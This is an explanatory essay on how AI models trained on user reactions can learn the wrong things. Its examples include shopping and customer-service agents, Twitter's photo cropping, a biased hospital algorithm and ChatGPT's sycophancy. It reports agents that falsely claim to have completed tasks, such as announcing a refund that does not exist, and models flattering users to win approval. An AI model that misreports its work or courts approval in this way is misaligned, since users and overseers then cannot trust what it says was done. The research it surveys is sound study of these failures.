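The model learned quickly from its own judgement and then lost most of what it had learned. Runs in which it judged itself without the user's feedback averaged 55 after one week and half that after two. When Kongsilp continued the version that also used the user's feedback for a year, its score peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended at 5, while a run judged by the true outcome ended at 61. The comparison is slightly biased in favour of the true outcome, because with every other judge the model also retried failed tasks and was trained on the difference between the two attempts. That extra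 training may have caused some of the decline.

No failure got past the stated verdict, but it produced at most seven lessons in two weeks. Three of its five runs still reached 54 or more, and the other two hardly improved.

### Thanks for trying

Real users don't label their reactions as approval or disapproval, so Kongsilp built a separate model to interpret them. It received the request, the user's words and what the user did next, but never the result. It also stayed fixed throughout each run, so the nightly training couldn't make its judgments more lenient.

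The first version of the reader worked fairly well when the simulated user had one stock sentence for each outcome. Kongsilp then made the simulated users more realistic, so some thanked the assistant for trying and left. One user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly and said he would leave it for now. The second version of the reader gave this attempt the top score with 92% confidence, so the model learned from it. Learning from attempts like this ruined three of the first night's five runs, whose scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

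The third version first checks whether a reaction gives a clear verdict on the result, and scores only reactions that do. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite surrenders and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This difference matters a lot on the first night, because an untrained model buys nothing in about 24 of 30 attempts, and Kongsilp's simulated user gives up after half of those. By a rough calculation, if the reader mistakes 15.8% of those 12 surrenders for success, about two failures get into the first night's training. At 1.0%, a failure gets in on about one in eight first nights.

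One of the third version's five runs was unlucky in this way and fell to 0 after learning from a single surrender. The other four were at 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures.

Nobody knows why the gains faded in the runs with the strict third reader. Those runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 in the runs judged by the true outcome, because the strict reader passed over most good attempts. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity is the whole explanation, since runs with the first reader held their gains with even fewer lessons. But those runs lasted only two weeks, and the third reader's runs had also held their gains for that long. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would settle the question.

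### How the damage builds up

One bad lesson can ruin a run because the model's own attempts become its later training data. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the chance that the judge accepts a success, and b the chance that it accepts a failure. The share of failures among the lessons is then (1 − s)b / [(1 − s)b + sa]. With a = 12% and b = 1%, which are close to the third reader's rates, about 5% of the lessons are failures if the model succeeds 60% of the time. That share rises to 25% if the success rate falls to 20%, and to 80% if it falls to 2%. The judge is equally accurate in each case, but at a 2% success rate almost all the attempts it sees are failures. In the three ruined runs, 96–100% of all lessons were failures.

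Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the rank correlation between the share of failures among the lessons and the final exam score was −0.81. A correlation of −1 would mean that runs with more failures always scored lower. The figure overstates how much the lessons mattered, because a run that has already collapsed can produce only failures. It also includes the true-outcome runs, which all had no failures and ended at about the same high score. Without them, the correlation is −0.61. Among the runs where the model judged itself, the share of failures hardly distinguished good runs from bad ones.

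The first night is better evidence because all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 ended below 6, and the one that ended at 6 had never learned anything.

However, these runs test a fairly crude skill. The untrained model bought something in 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of correct lessons it did so in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better. It had mostly learned to press the button that completes a purchase, and a collapsed model had mostly stopped pressing it. A subtler skill might take longer to lose, and the loss might be harder to notice.

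### When the customer sees only the conversation

Kongsilp then moved the third reader to τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the assistant changes bookings, orders and phone plans. A program checks the company's database to determine whether the assistant succeeded. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation. The models practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with three runs for each combination of model and judge.

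In one conversation, a customer asked the assistant to cancel all upcoming flights. The assistant didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was everything. The reader correctly classified this as approval, with 99% confidence. The customer was satisfied and had no way of knowing that the flights were still booked. Of the 444 conversations the reader accepted across both model sizes, 80% were failures of this kind.

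| Exam tasks completed by the larger model | Learning from the true outcome | Learning from reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Telecom (never practised) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |
| All tasks | 23% → 13% | 23% → 4% |

The damage is less certain than the 80% figure. With three runs on each side, the final difference between 13% and 4% could be due to chance, and Kongsilp ran no comparison without training. The airline results are the clearest, because all three runs with the true outcome ended at 35% and none of the others ended above 6%. The smaller model did slightly better with reactions than with the true outcome (15% against 13%), probably because it learned from so few conversations.

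Before any training, the reader found approval after 30% of failed airline tasks and only 6% of completed ones, so airline customers' approval was a misleading sign of success. Some airline tasks call for a refusal, and a customer probably leaves happier when the assistant wrongly makes a forbidden change than when it correctly refuses. In retail, the reader found approval after 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones. Retail customers could apparently learn more from the conversation about how the task had gone.

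### A refund that may not exist

Misread feedback and uninformed feedback need different fixes. The loafers buyer knew he had no loafers, so interpreting his feedback better could recover that fact. But the airline customer expressed thanks without knowing about the flights, so no interpretation of that feedback can recover the missing information.

Suppose an assistant tells customers that it has issued their $120 refund, and this is true 70% of the time. Customers see the same message whether or not the refund was issued, and 90% say thanks in either case. The chance that the refund exists, given that the customer said thanks, is 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9), or 70%, the same as before the customer replied. If customers could see their bank accounts, and only 10% of those without a refund said thanks, the chance would be 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. In general, if a reaction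 depends only on what the user saw in the conversation, then P(success | conversation, reaction) = P(success | conversation).

Training on users' thanks can make matters worse by rewarding false claims over honest admissions of failure, as ratings did in the simulated booking experiment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper on evaluators who see only part of an AI's work, derives the same incentive to hide failures. It also finds an opposite incentive, to show more of the work than evaluators want. In its example, evaluators judge a software installation from a log, and the AI may produce a long one so that they don't underrate its work.

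### Larger models and real customers

Kongsilp's models failed most of their tasks, which is one reason so many of the thanked conversations were failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench conversations by eight far larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, the assistant claimed to have done the job. In one case, it announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. But these models usually succeeded. If customers had thanked the assistant after every real success and every false claim, about one thanked conversation in nine would have been a failure. That is much lower than 80%, but a developer training on thanks would still be teaching the assistant to make false claims.

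Only 3% of the telecom failures involved a false claim. Telecom customers carry out some of the steps on their own phones and can check whether they worked. This fits the argument about what users can see, but telecom tasks differ in other ways too. Advani calls for more tests of this kind before attributing the low rate to customers' checks.

Later models still make false claims. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now measures false claims of completion in its Claude 5 models and has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims to users without verifying them.

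All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and Gemini 3 Flash imitates customers poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer on an earlier version of the same benchmark. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, people scored 92.7 against one another and Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.4. Simulators were generally more polite and less likely to accuse the assistant of anything, so real customers might give fewer misleading thanks.

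But the people in that study also judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, even though they could see some of the assistant's tool use, which an ordinary customer couldn't. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the check, which can reject a valid solution that its designers hadn't expected. The participants were also playing a role and had no money at stake. The figure is therefore too high as an estimate of how often customers miss a real failure, but it makes it hard to dismiss Kongsilp's result as an effect of the simulated users being polite.

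### How often people check

Most evidence on how often people check an agent's finished work is indirect. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2025. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. Some checked only when a result looked suspicious, which would not help with a plausible message about a refund. The survey covered generative AI in general rather than agents in particular, and respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

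Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined users' behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude produced something like a document or an app, perhaps because it looked finished. They may have tested it outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Those requests come before the agent acts, and most are probably for routine actions, so the approval rate is weak evidence of whether people inspect the result.

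Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users of agents about different kinds of failure. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Checking an agent's answer also takes effort, because the user has to find the few steps that matter. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, analysed 96 web tasks and found that an agent took about 12 steps on average, of which only three mattered for verifying its answer.

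Users discover some false reports quickly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the user tried again immediately and the program still hung. In another case, an agent working on a dropdown updated one form and reported that all its changes were in place, but separate controls on the same page still used plain text boxes. A user who opened only the updated form could easily have thanked the agent.

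### Better lessons

Ignoring unclear reactions, as the third reader did, protects against misread politeness, but it is hard to do. The much larger model that Kongsilp used to train the reader mistook about half of the sarcastic reactions for approval, even though it had written them. The third reader did well partly because Kongsilp built it after seeing the loafers failure and put an almost identical example in its instructions. Ignoring unclear reactions also doesn't help when a mistaken customer sincerely thanks the assistant.

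When users cannot see the result, the developer needs a verified outcome, such as a payment record showing the refund. Kongsilp recommends combining such outcomes with user reactions but did not test the combination. Checking only the conversations in which users thanked the assistant would probably lose most of the benefit. The larger model would have had 47 correct lessons from a total of 90 days of work, or about one every two days, compared with about five a day when every conversation was checked.

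Asking another model for its opinion is a poor substitute for checking the record. Advani tested whether five models could detect false claims of success, and in one test gave them the task's full requirements. On a scale where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, no model scored above 0.65. The models tended to accept claims from an assistant that sounded confident.

Correct lessons can also do harm if most of them come from one kind of task. About three quarters of the true-outcome lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often, and the models' scores on telecom tasks fell in all six runs. Training on an even mix of tasks might prevent this, but nobody has tried it in this loop.

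When no record of the result exists, the developer can wait for its consequences. A customer who thanked the assistant for a refund may write again two weeks later to ask where the money is, and a returned parcel or cancelled booking can reveal a bad purchase without a rating. *RLHS* (2025) avoids this delay by having users act on a chatbot's advice and see a simulated outcome before they give feedback. This works only as well as the simulation, which would have to predict that the refund never arrived. Waiting for the real consequence is more reliable, but a model that trains every night would have been updated 14 times before the customer wrote again.

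The assistant can also show the customer the evidence at the time. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them with the same filters and searches applied. In a trial with 14 people, it made checking faster and less tiring. For a refund, a link to the entry in the company's payment system would be enough, as long as the payment system, not the assistant, generates the link.

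## Design flaws that users found and flaws they could not see

The airline customer could have discovered that the flights were still booked by checking one record. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo previews seemed to favour some faces, and the company eventually stopped using the model responsible. Other flaws are harder to find because each result looks reasonable on its own. In 2019, researchers exposed a bias in an algorithm that chose hospital patients for extra care, and neither the patients nor their doctors could have noticed this bias.

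### Twitter's photo previews

When a photo was too large for the preview, Twitter showed only part of it. A model trained on records of where people look in pictures scored each point on a grid, and the software cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point. If two people stood far apart, the preview showed only one of them.

In September 2020, users began to suspect that the model preferred lighter skin, so they posted images with two faces to see which one Twitter would show in the preview. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes a preview of a Zoom call that showed a white man instead of his Black colleague, and a preview of an image of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell that showed McConnell. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) points out that a screenshot could not convey the effect, because readers of the posts were seeing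 Twitter's own software make the choice.

One user objected that single examples could not prove a systematic bias, and another ran 92 trials with standard portraits. In its first response, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, Twitter said its own tests had shown no racial or gender bias, but admitted it should have anticipated the risk. Twitter had made 200 comparisons for each pair of demographic groups. In a sample that size, chance alone can easily move the result by 7 percentage points in either direction, so a preference of 54% to 46% could have been mistaken for no preference.

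Twitter then ran a larger study, which it said users' feedback had prompted (*Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*, 2021). Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used photos of celebrities in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one photo from each, placed the two side by side and recorded which person the model chose, repeating this 10,000 times. The model clearly favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. Between a white woman and a Black man, it chose the woman 63.5% of the time. The study's fairness measure divides one group's rate by the other's, so equal treatment gives 1 and this pair gives 36.5/63.5, or about 0.57.

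The margin of error was one percentage point, but it covers the random pairing, not the choice of photos. There were 213 pictures of white women, and a different set might have given a different figure.

The racial preference also depended on how the researchers presented the photos. When they scored each photo separately and compared the top scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. This would also explain why the user's 92 trials, on a white background, had favoured Black faces, although Yee and colleagues call the explanation speculative. Users were right that the model treated groups differently, but their best-known examples made the racial preference look more consistent than it was. The model's preference for women was larger, but it had not been users' main complaint.

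Users had also complained that previews sometimes showed a woman's body instead of her face. In a sample of 100 photos of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, usually because the model had picked a jersey number or a badge. This also happened in photos of men. Yee and colleagues still consider such crops harmful to women, because people who see the preview don't know why the photo was cropped that way.

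Always choosing the highest score made small differences matter more. If one face scored 0.50 and the other 0.49, the model chose the first every time anyone posted that image. Twitter could have chosen at random in proportion to the scores, but then the same photo would have produced unpredictable previews. Instead, it stopped using the model for cropping and showed photos much as users had uploaded them, first for a small group in March 2021 and then for everyone in May. It explained that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". The change dealt with the complaints about both race and women's bodies without anyone having to settle exactly how biased the model was.

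### The hospital algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) examined a commercial tool that gives each patient a risk score. Health systems use such tools on roughly 200 million people in the United States each year to decide who should get extra help from nurses and more appointments. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for this extra care, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

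The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Care for sicker people generally costs more, and insurers already record costs. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score as a White patient.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

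| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more. They also made fewer routine visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, which is consistent with having trouble getting ordinary care.

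Patients whom the algorithm passed over probably never knew it had considered them. Their doctors could read their records, but a score just below the threshold does not look wrong for someone with five illnesses, because some illnesses are cheap to treat. Comparing a few patients wouldn't have helped much, since the gap was about one illness on average and individuals vary far more than that. Doctors could recommend patients whom the algorithm had not selected automatically, but this doesn't seem to have corrected much, since Black patients made up 18.2% of those in the programme and 17.7% of the automatic selections.

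A simple comparison by race might have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who were about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected. The fault appears only in a comparison of patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues tested for bias by checking whether E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black], where R is the score and Y is the outcome of interest. The equation means that White and Black patients with the same score have the same average outcome. An algorithm can pass this test when Y is cost but fail it when Y is health. The researchers could test health because they had diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs for the same patients, which outside researchers rarely get.

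The remedy also differed from Twitter's. The researchers found that changing what the algorithm predicted could reduce the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Hospitals could therefore keep using an algorithm to choose patients, as long as it no longer used cost alone to measure need.

### When users catch a flaw

These cases suggest five conditions that help users catch a flaw.

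| Condition | Photo previews | Hospital algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is visible in one use | Yes, with two faces in one image | No |
| Users know what should have happened | Mostly: the preview should not leave someone out because of skin colour | No: nobody knows a patient's correct score |
| It annoys them | Yes | No: patients don't know what they missed |
| Others can repeat it | Yes, by posting the same image | Only with confidential medical records |
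| Someone at the company acts | Yes, within about eight months | Users had nothing to report |

Twitter's users met the first condition by testing the model on images with two faces. A preference between groups normally appears only over many photos, but each of these images showed publicly which face the model favored. A similar test would probably have failed on the hospital algorithm. It calculated scores from insurance claims, so two invented patients with identical claims should have received identical scores. The algorithm was biased because Black patients tended to be sicker than other patients with the same claims.

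Many of the chatbot flaws that matter most, such as confirming a user's delusions or falsely reporting a refund, don't meet the third condition because the people affected may well be grateful.

### How Reddit users detect flattery

ChatGPT's sycophancy meets the conditions for some users but not for others. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum independent of OpenAI. By then, users' complaints had forced OpenAI to withdraw its April update. The researchers looked for themes by reading, then used word lists to estimate how common each one was.

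The easiest sign to spot was stock praise at the start of an answer. One programmer reported wanting to scream whenever ChatGPT complimented a question before answering it. Many users considered this flattery irritating rather than harmful.

Unjustified agreement was harder to detect, and users had to devise tests for it. A startup founder proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT approved them all. Others pretended to be someone else, rephrased a question to see whether the answer changed, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. Most of these tests require the user to know the right answer already or get a second opinion. The man with the café plan could submit a terrible plan and learn that ChatGPT praises bad plans too, but he still wouldn't know whether his own rent was too high.

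Comparisons from memory are less reliable. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that later versions became too agreeable. OpenAI gave nearly the opposite account, saying that it withdrew the late-April version because it was too flattering.

Flattery is also harder to reproduce than a bad crop. Twitter's model cropped the same image the same way every time, whereas ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts and can depend on a user's saved memories and instructions. A second user who tries the same prompt and gets a frank answer hasn't disproved the first user's complaint.

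Many users dealt with the flattery themselves. About 8% of the discussion concerned prompts or settings meant to reduce it. One user advised others to ask neutrally about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than ask whether a banana had made them ill. Others skimmed past the compliments, switched to a competitor such as Grok, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. These responses are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't learn from them what went wrong. They may also make its ratings more misleading. If people who dislike flattery leave or change their settings, a larger share of the votes on the default version will come from people who like it.

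Some users valued ChatGPT's agreeableness. They said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental-health crisis, and some credited it with saving their lives. One, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling struggling people that seeking help had taken courage. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt the amount of agreement to the situation instead of trying to eliminate it.

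Part of this disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy. Telling someone in distress that it took courage to ask for help is kind and probably true, so it need not count. In a harder case, from an article users were discussing, a woman going through a divorce found ChatGPT helpful although it only flattered her. One user argued that flattery was exactly what she needed, but nobody knew whether she would have done better with a chatbot that sometimes challenged her.

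Using word lists, the study measured positive feeling about sycophancy at 9.96% of the discussion and negative feeling at 9.46%. These figures are too rough to show that opinion was evenly divided. The search terms included general words such as "letter", "press" and "political", and counting emotional words can easily misclassify sarcasm as praise.

The sample also leaves out people who never noticed the flattery, since they had no reason to post about it. One user had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it. After many other people recognised that the chatbot tended to please its users, this user lost confidence in the project and gave it up. A month earlier, the same person might have posted nothing, or recommended ChatGPT for its advice.

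### Audits and reports from outside

Users cannot report the results of tests like these through a rating button, but they can publish them, as they did with Twitter's previews, and researchers can then repeat the tests on a larger scale. Twitter helped by releasing the code for its analysis and opening the cropping algorithm to the public. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside study that also covered Google's cropping tool, reported that Twitter's technical paper listed three public sources of training data, while a company blog post also mentioned third-party data. The discrepancy is small, but it matters to anyone trying to trace where a bias came from.

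Open code isn't always enough to reveal a flaw. The design researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock called Twitter's decision a step forward, but said that companies also need internal teams working on bias and harm (Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021)). The hospital algorithm supports this view, because outsiders needed patients' health records as well as the code to find its fault, and a hospital or its supplier can obtain those records much more easily.

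An outsider who finds a flaw can also report it directly to the developer. A useful report includes the exact input, the result, the date or version, and what should have happened. For a chatbot, it should also include how many attempts produced the fault, since one bad answer could be a rare accident. The developer needs staff who can investigate these reports, and promising not to punish people for careful testing would encourage more reports. Telling one company may not be enough, because other models can have the same flaw. When Yee and colleagues tried their jersey photos on another publicly available cropping model, it made the same mistakes.

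### The European duty to monitor

Users can report only the problems they notice. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to look for problems themselves after selling a system. They must actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from organisations that use the system or from other sources.

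The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and assisting in surgery among the high-risk uses. Its examples do not include photo cropping or general chatbot conversation, so Article 72 would probably do nothing about the flaws that Twitter and Reddit users found. A European version of the hospital algorithm might count as high-risk, because the category covers some systems that control access to essential services.

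The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 72 formally begins to apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
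| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical equipment |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the monitoring duty as in force since August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements start later, so companies have few requirements to check their systems against before December 2027.

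Unless they are intended for public authorities, systems already on the market when those requirements begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private hospital could keep using an old algorithm for years without its provider having to monitor it under the Act. The exemption also gives the provider a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would correct a fault as serious as predicting cost instead of need.

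The same regulation makes it easier to look for such faults by now letting companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and anonymised or artificial data would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. For systems outside the high-risk category, the regulation permits these checks but does not require them.

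A monitoring plan also has to measure the right outcome. If the provider had monitored only how well the hospital algorithm predicted costs, it could have concluded every year that the algorithm was working.

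## Why a system can pass its checks and still do harm

Long before chatbots existed, sociologists and safety engineers studied plans that met their targets but still did damage because people were monitoring the wrong outcome. AI researchers have since worked out part of the problem mathematically.

### Why plans have unexpected results

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published an article on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the causes he identified: ignorance, complexity, error, the "imperious immediacy of interests", basic values, and predictions that become public.

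Ignorance and complexity are the most excusable causes of unexpected results. Another cause is error, which includes trusting a habit because it worked before, as a company might trust A/B tests because they had picked good versions in the past. Values can also lead to unexpected results when people follow a principle without considering the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can help prevent what it predicts. One of Merton's examples was Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer, which helped prevent that outcome by encouraging workers to organise.

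Immediacy of interests means that someone wants the intended result too much to look for other consequences, even ones they could have foreseen. For example, a team with a target for daily users has little reason to ask whether the people who come back most often are doing well.

### Accidents in which every part works

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In his theory, these accidents result from a combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling, both defined in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand.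 Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving people little time to step in.

Kongsilp's shopping assistant was tightly coupled in this sense, because one misread thank-you could change the model overnight. A staff trial between versions would have loosened the coupling but slowed the model's learning.

Safeguards can make a system more complex and create new kinds of accident, as Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*. In 1966, at an experimental reactor in Michigan, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The filter in the simulated booking experiment had a milder side effect, leading the chatbot to talk customers out of booking.

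The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes accidents in which no part fails. One happened at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the reactor had received catalyst, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

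More reliable parts would not have prevented this, because the sensor, the computer and the valves all worked. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can test how reliably a valve opens before knowing where it will be installed, but has to know the rest of the plant to say whether the valve is safe.

Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful can depend on who receives it. "I'm proud of you" is harmless to someone who has passed an exam but dangerous to someone who has stopped taking his medication because he hears voices. A test of tone can't distinguish the two cases unless it takes the user's situation into account. Testing the whole system isn't enough either if nobody measures the harm, as happened with flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

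Leveson's remedy is to start with the harm and work backwards to rules that the design, the operators and the managers must enforce. For a chatbot, one rule might be that it never confirms a delusion, even if doing so would please the user. Developers could then write tests for that rule before seeing the chatbot break it.

### When the score leaves something out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), considers an objective that omits something people care about one of the most common faults in AI design. This fault can be hard to notice at first, and a small example shows why.

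Suppose a chatbot has one unit of effort to divide between candour, c, and warmth, w, so that c + w = 1. Users benefit from both, with diminishing returns, so let the true value to them be √c + √w. The developer measures only approval, which is √w, and trains the chatbot to increase it.

| Candour | Warmth | Approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
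| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The chatbot starts out candid but cold. As it moves to an even split between candor and warmth, users become happier and better off, so a test that shows an improvement at this stage is correct. After that, users' approval keeps rising while the true value they get falls, and by the end they are worse off than at the start.

Approval keeps rising after true value starts to fall. As warmth increases, approval changes at a rate of 1/(2√w), which is always positive. True value changes at a rate of 1/(2√w) − 1/(2√c), which is zero at the even split and negative beyond it. A developer who takes the early gains as proof that approval is a good target will train past the best point.

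*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, a person values L qualities of the world, but a machine's objective counts only J of them (J < L). More of any quality is better, but resources are limited, so the world can't have unlimited amounts of them all. The objective never changes, and the machine keeps improving its score until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

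If the system settles into a final state, every quality missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by reducing a missing quality further and using the freed resources to improve a quality the objective includes.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. The stronger result needs two further assumptions. First, for any level of value u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u must form a bounded, closed set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns help make this true. Second, at least one quality the designer left out must be able to fall far enough. If both assumptions hold, the machine eventually brings the value down to u or below, whatever u is and whichever qualities the designer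 chose to count.

In the table, the loss is limited because candour can't go below zero and true value can't go below 1. If true value were ln c + ln w instead, it would start at −2.41, peak at −1.39 at the even split, and fall without limit as candour approached zero. Only this version meets the theorem's conditions for unlimited loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the early gains with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers' objective counts only revenue and engagement quality. The total of all four rises at first, levels off and then drops. The same happens whichever two the objective counts.

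For chatbots, the theorem's weakest assumption is that the qualities compete. A rude and evasive chatbot can become both warmer and more candid, and a good reply to the café owner would be clear about his rent while still being kind about his effort. The trade-off appears only when the chatbot can't improve one quality without making another worse. Developers also stop training well before approval reaches its maximum, and they usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. So the theorem explains why optimising harder for approval can eventually do harm, but it can't be used to predict how much harm an actual update will do.

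The paper's first remedy is to stop the machine from changing the qualities missing from its objective, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The second is to keep revising the objective so that it counts whatever currently matters most. At c = 0.1, for example, a little more candour is worth three times as much as a little more warmth, so the developer should start rewarding candour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions lead to real improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to keep up.

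However, the person in their model can see the state of every quality, including those missing from the target. A developer that doesn't measure candour couldn't tell from its scores when to change the target.

### Changes that a test before release cannot measure

Even a complete objective can become outdated, because people find new uses for a product. Personal advice was much less common on ChatGPT a year before the April update, so a set of questions that represented its use in 2024 could have missed much of what people asked in 2025. The product can cause this change itself, since a warmer chatbot is likely to attract more people who want company.

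Harm can also occur after the measurement ends. The café owner rates the chatbot's praise the same afternoon and runs out of money the following spring. Leveson gives the example of the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where the owners had removed refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff over time. No single decision made the plant dangerous, and a similar leak the year before had not been catastrophic. A manager who judged each saving by what happened that month would have had little reason to reverse it.

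Changes in the users are the hardest to measure. In the *Science* experiments, a single conversation with an approving chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and more inclined to use it again. If that effect lasts and builds up, the chatbot is influencing the people whose ratings are used to train it.

Suppose 1,000 users compare a candid version of a model with a flattering one and split evenly, and the company releases the flattering one. A year later, 50 of the 500 who preferred candour have got used to praise and now expect it, so a second vote favours flattery by 550 to 450. The company would probably conclude that it chose well, although its own product changed those 50 users' preferences.

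The company could get almost the same result without anyone changing their mind. If 100 of the people who preferred candour leave, flattery wins 500 to 400, or 56%, compared with 55% in the first case. To find out which happened, the company would have to keep a random group on the candid version for the year, then question both groups, including the people who left.

There is little evidence on how strong this effect is. The *Science* experiments measured people's attitudes straight after the conversation, so the change may fade within a day. But if tastes shift over months, better measurement won't fully solve the problem. Someone who disliked flattery in January and sincerely enjoys it in December has given two honest answers, and the company has to decide which one to follow. The theorem about missing qualities doesn't address this choice, because it assumes that what people value never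 changes.

### More capable systems

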